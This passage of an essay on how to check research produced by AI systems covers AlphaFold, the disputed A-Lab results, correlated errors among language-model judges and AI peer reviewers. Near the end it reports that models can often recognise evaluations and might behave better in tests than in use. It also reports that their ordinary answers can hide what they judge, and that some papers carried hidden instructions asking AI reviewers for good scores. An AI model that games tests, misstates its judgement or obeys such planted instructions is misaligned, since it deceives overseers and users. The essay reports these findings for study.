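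The main score, GDT, averages the percentages of amino acids predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4, and assessors judged many of its predictions comparable to experimental results.

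No entrant could have trained on the answers or tuned a model to them, so this is a stricter test than AIMIP, where the held-back decade was already public. A good score still supports only predictions of the kind tested. It is little evidence of accuracy on proteins without a fixed shape, which have no single structure to compare a prediction with.

### New materials and expert reading

An experiment can also be hard to interpret. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

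Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis fitted the data poorly and overlooked disorder, in which two elements share a position in the crystal. Disorder is common in real crystals, but the predicted ones had a separate position for each element, and many of the disordered versions were already known. The Berkeley team replied that they had meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and conceded that a person could analyse the measurements better.

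Both sides had the same measurements, so more automated experiments of the same kind would not have settled the dispute. Specialists outside the project had to read the raw data. A user of such a system should ask whether anyone independent has read its raw data, particularly if the same software both proposes a material and judges whether the robots have made it.

Researchers can't check a projection of an unseen climate with a formal verifier, a known answer that was withheld or an existing measurement. Research by language models is often similarly hard to check, for instance when a model reviews a field, explains a result or forecasts what an experiment will find.

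### Counterparts of the climate checks

Each check on a climate model has a rough counterpart for this kind of research.

| Check on a climate model | Counterpart for a language model's research |
|---|---|
| Tests on shifts with a known outcome | Training on easy problems and testing on harder ones |
| Uniform warming and conservation laws | Extreme cases with a known answer, and quantities that must not change |
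| Removing or freezing one input | Removing a data set, assumption or source that a conclusion rests on |
| Spread of an ensemble | Agreement among different language models |
| Record of earlier projections | Record of earlier results, with the failed attempts |

Training on easy problems and testing on harder ones resembles training an emulator on one season and testing it on another. Peter Hase and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. This is encouraging, but people could already answer the hard questions in that study. An unsolved research problem may be difficult in a different way, just as the 2080s will differ from the present in more than temperature.

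Known limits are cheap to check. Suppose an AI system has to derive the kinetic energy of an object with mass m and speed v, where c is the speed of light. At low speeds the answer must approach the familiar ½mv². With γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), the correct formula is

(γ − 1)mc²,

and it passes. But so does the incorrect formula

½(γ² − 1)mc².

At 80 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.67. The correct formula gives 0.67mc², and the incorrect one gives 0.89mc², which is a third too high, in a range where nobody has checked it. Similarly, a climate model can conserve energy and still predict the wrong amount of warming.

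Removing one input at a time works best for results that a computer can rerun. If someone deletes a lemma from a Lean proof, every later step that needs it stops compiling. With a data analysis, a reviewer can leave out one data set and see whether the conclusion still holds. For a written argument, the nearest equivalent is to check each source separately. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found that language models overstated what related papers had established, but recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check the papers' full texts one at a time. Asking a model why it reached a conclusion is a poor substitute for these tests, because its explanation also needs checking.

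### Agreement among language models

Agreement among language models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems, because the models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Some of this must be because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. More accurate models may therefore be less able to catch each other's mistakes, although they make fewer.

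Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more such judges can never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. By the same formula, the ten learned weather models that Garg and colleagues compared are worth about 1.6 independent models.

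All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they all agreed. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, hardly better than its best member at 71.8, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel. Many of these questions are ambiguous enough for people to disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The judges' errors could be less correlated on questions with a definite answer.

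Adding more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same kinds of question and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Choosing the judges differently helped somewhat. Replacing at most two members of a small panel raised a measure of its diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and made the panel slightly more accurate. These changes replaced strong models that duplicated one another with individually weaker ones.

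Models' errors are also correlated when they forecast future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

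### Language models as reviewers

Language models already write many peer reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, an AI-detection company, that AI wrote 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many mistakes such reviewers catch by inserting errors into papers from eight fields. The errors were false claims, faulty reasoning, altered formulas, and flaws in experiments or their analysis. The best system caught 71.6 per cent of them when it ran on GPT-5.5, and between 33.0 and 68.1 per cent when it ran on five other models. All six models together caught 83.3 per cent.

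If the six models had missed errors independently, the share missed by all of them would have been

0.284 × 0.319 × 0.474 × 0.442 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.007.

If the six models had missed errors independently of one another, together they would have caught about 99 per cent, but about one error in six got past all of them. The gap comes partly from shared blind spots and partly from some errors being harder for any reviewer to find. Pooling the models' comments also pools their false alarms, which were already among the most common complaints from people who used the system. The models ran without their extended reasoning mode, so today's systems may do better.

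*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared language models with human experts at appraising papers on microbes and cancer. The models' longer answers overlapped with the experts' about as much as the experts' did with one another. However, GPT-5 scored the overlap and was also one of the models tested. The models found some errors that the human evaluator had missed, but two of the models also reported errors they had invented or distorted.

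An AI reviewer can also favour work that resembles its own. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched papers by people. Two human annotators judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, and they preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements (57 per cent) and the AI paper in 10 (33 per cent). This is a small sample, and choosing the largest gaps exaggerates the disagreement between AI reviewers and people, because some of those gaps will have been due to chance.

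*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference that faced this problem. Its organisers adjusted the instructions for three AI reviewers until their scores matched human scores on past ICLR papers, then used them on papers by AI authors. These papers differed from the ones used for tuning, so the earlier match could not show that the scores would still be right. The organisers had human experts review the 79 papers that passed the first round, without seeing the AI reviews. This could catch bad papers that the AI reviewers had liked, but not good ones that they had rejected.

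### Where the analogy fails

An emulator can exploit a flaw in a test, as cBottle did when it used sea temperatures to identify the date. But it has no notion of being tested, and its response to a given input does not depend on whether that input is part of a test. A language model can pick up signs of a test from the wording of a task. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that can tell the difference could behave better in tests than in use, so passing obvious tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use than it would be for an emulator. Checking a random sample of the model's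 ordinary work avoids much of this problem.

Language models can also produce arguments for their answers, and their written answers may not match the judgements they would give if asked directly. Zyskind gave models 40 research questions drawn from newly accepted papers. When he asked GPT-6-Astra for a judgement, it correctly classed 98 per cent of the questions as unstudied, but only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers made this plain. The gap was between 30 and 90 percentage points in all six leading systems, and across 22 models it tended to be larger in the more capable ones. In such cases, a user who read only the ordinary answer would have been misled even though the model had the right information.

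Zyskind reduced the problem by using a fixed format to build each answer from the model's judgement and separate checks of the cited papers. This raised the share of GPT-6-Astra's answers that were plain from 8 to 95 per cent. An emulator doesn't need this fix because it outputs only a prediction.

Unlike a climate simulation, a scientific paper can also contain text meant to manipulate whoever evaluates it. The Agents4Science organisers found and rejected two submissions that tried to manipulate the AI reviewers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* mentions papers at another conference, ICML 2025, with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for good scores.

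AI scientists also differ in choosing what to work on. In AIMIP, the organisers set the simulations, whereas an AI scientist may pick the hypothesis, the data, the analysis and the result to report. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release are roughly 9 per cent of them. The failures matter a great deal when the check is imperfect, but not for a proof that Lean has checked, because a valid proof is valid however many attempts came before it.

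Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers, of which 5 are sound and 95 contain one serious error each. A reviewer catches 71.6 per cent of the errors, like the best system in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, and never rejects a sound paper. The reviewer passes the 5 sound papers and about 27 flawed ones, so only 16 per cent of the papers that pass are sound. If 50 of the 100 had been sound, the same reviewer would have passed those 50 and about 14 flawed ones, and 78 per cent of the papers that passed would have been sound. A reader who sees only the papers that passed cannot tell these two cases apart.

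Developers should therefore disclose how many problems a system attempted, how many analyses it ran on each, and how they chose what to publish. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues for publishing the failed attempts themselves. It also suggests that AI reviewers are poor at judging flawed work because they have learned from a literature in which more than 85 per cent of results are positive. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

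### Explanation, track record or restriction

Some researchers think a scientific result should come with an explanation. Gavin Schmidt's complaint that emulators do not show why anything changes partly reflects this view, and the Chicago group wants models to be right for the right reasons. An explanation can indicate where a prediction will stop working, which a list of past successes cannot. But language models easily produce plausible explanations whether or not the result is right, and medicine and engineering rely on many things that worked before anyone could explain them. An explanation is most useful when it predicts something new that someone can test, such as what should happen when one input is held constant.

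Others would accept a good track record without an explanation. Weather centres do this with learned forecasts, and CASP gave biologists good reason to do it with AlphaFold. A record works well when new cases resemble old ones and outcomes arrive quickly, and a persuasive but empty explanation can't improve it. But people can score only the results they can check, so a system may do very well on those and worse on the rest. A language model's record also goes out of date quickly, because developers replace these models every few months.

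The most cautious position is to use AI only for results that people can check. This suits mathematics, where checking a result takes little work compared with discovering it and few decisions depend on an unproved theorem. Even there it has drawbacks. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage, and they worry about calls to do it as fast as possible.

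Outside mathematics, the main objection is that many decisions cannot wait for a check. A city that builds a hospital now has to assume something about how hot it will be in 2060. If it refuses every projection that nobody can verify, it will probably design for the climate of the past few decades. That design assumes the climate will be the same in 2060, which is also an unverified prediction, and the warming so far is good evidence against it.
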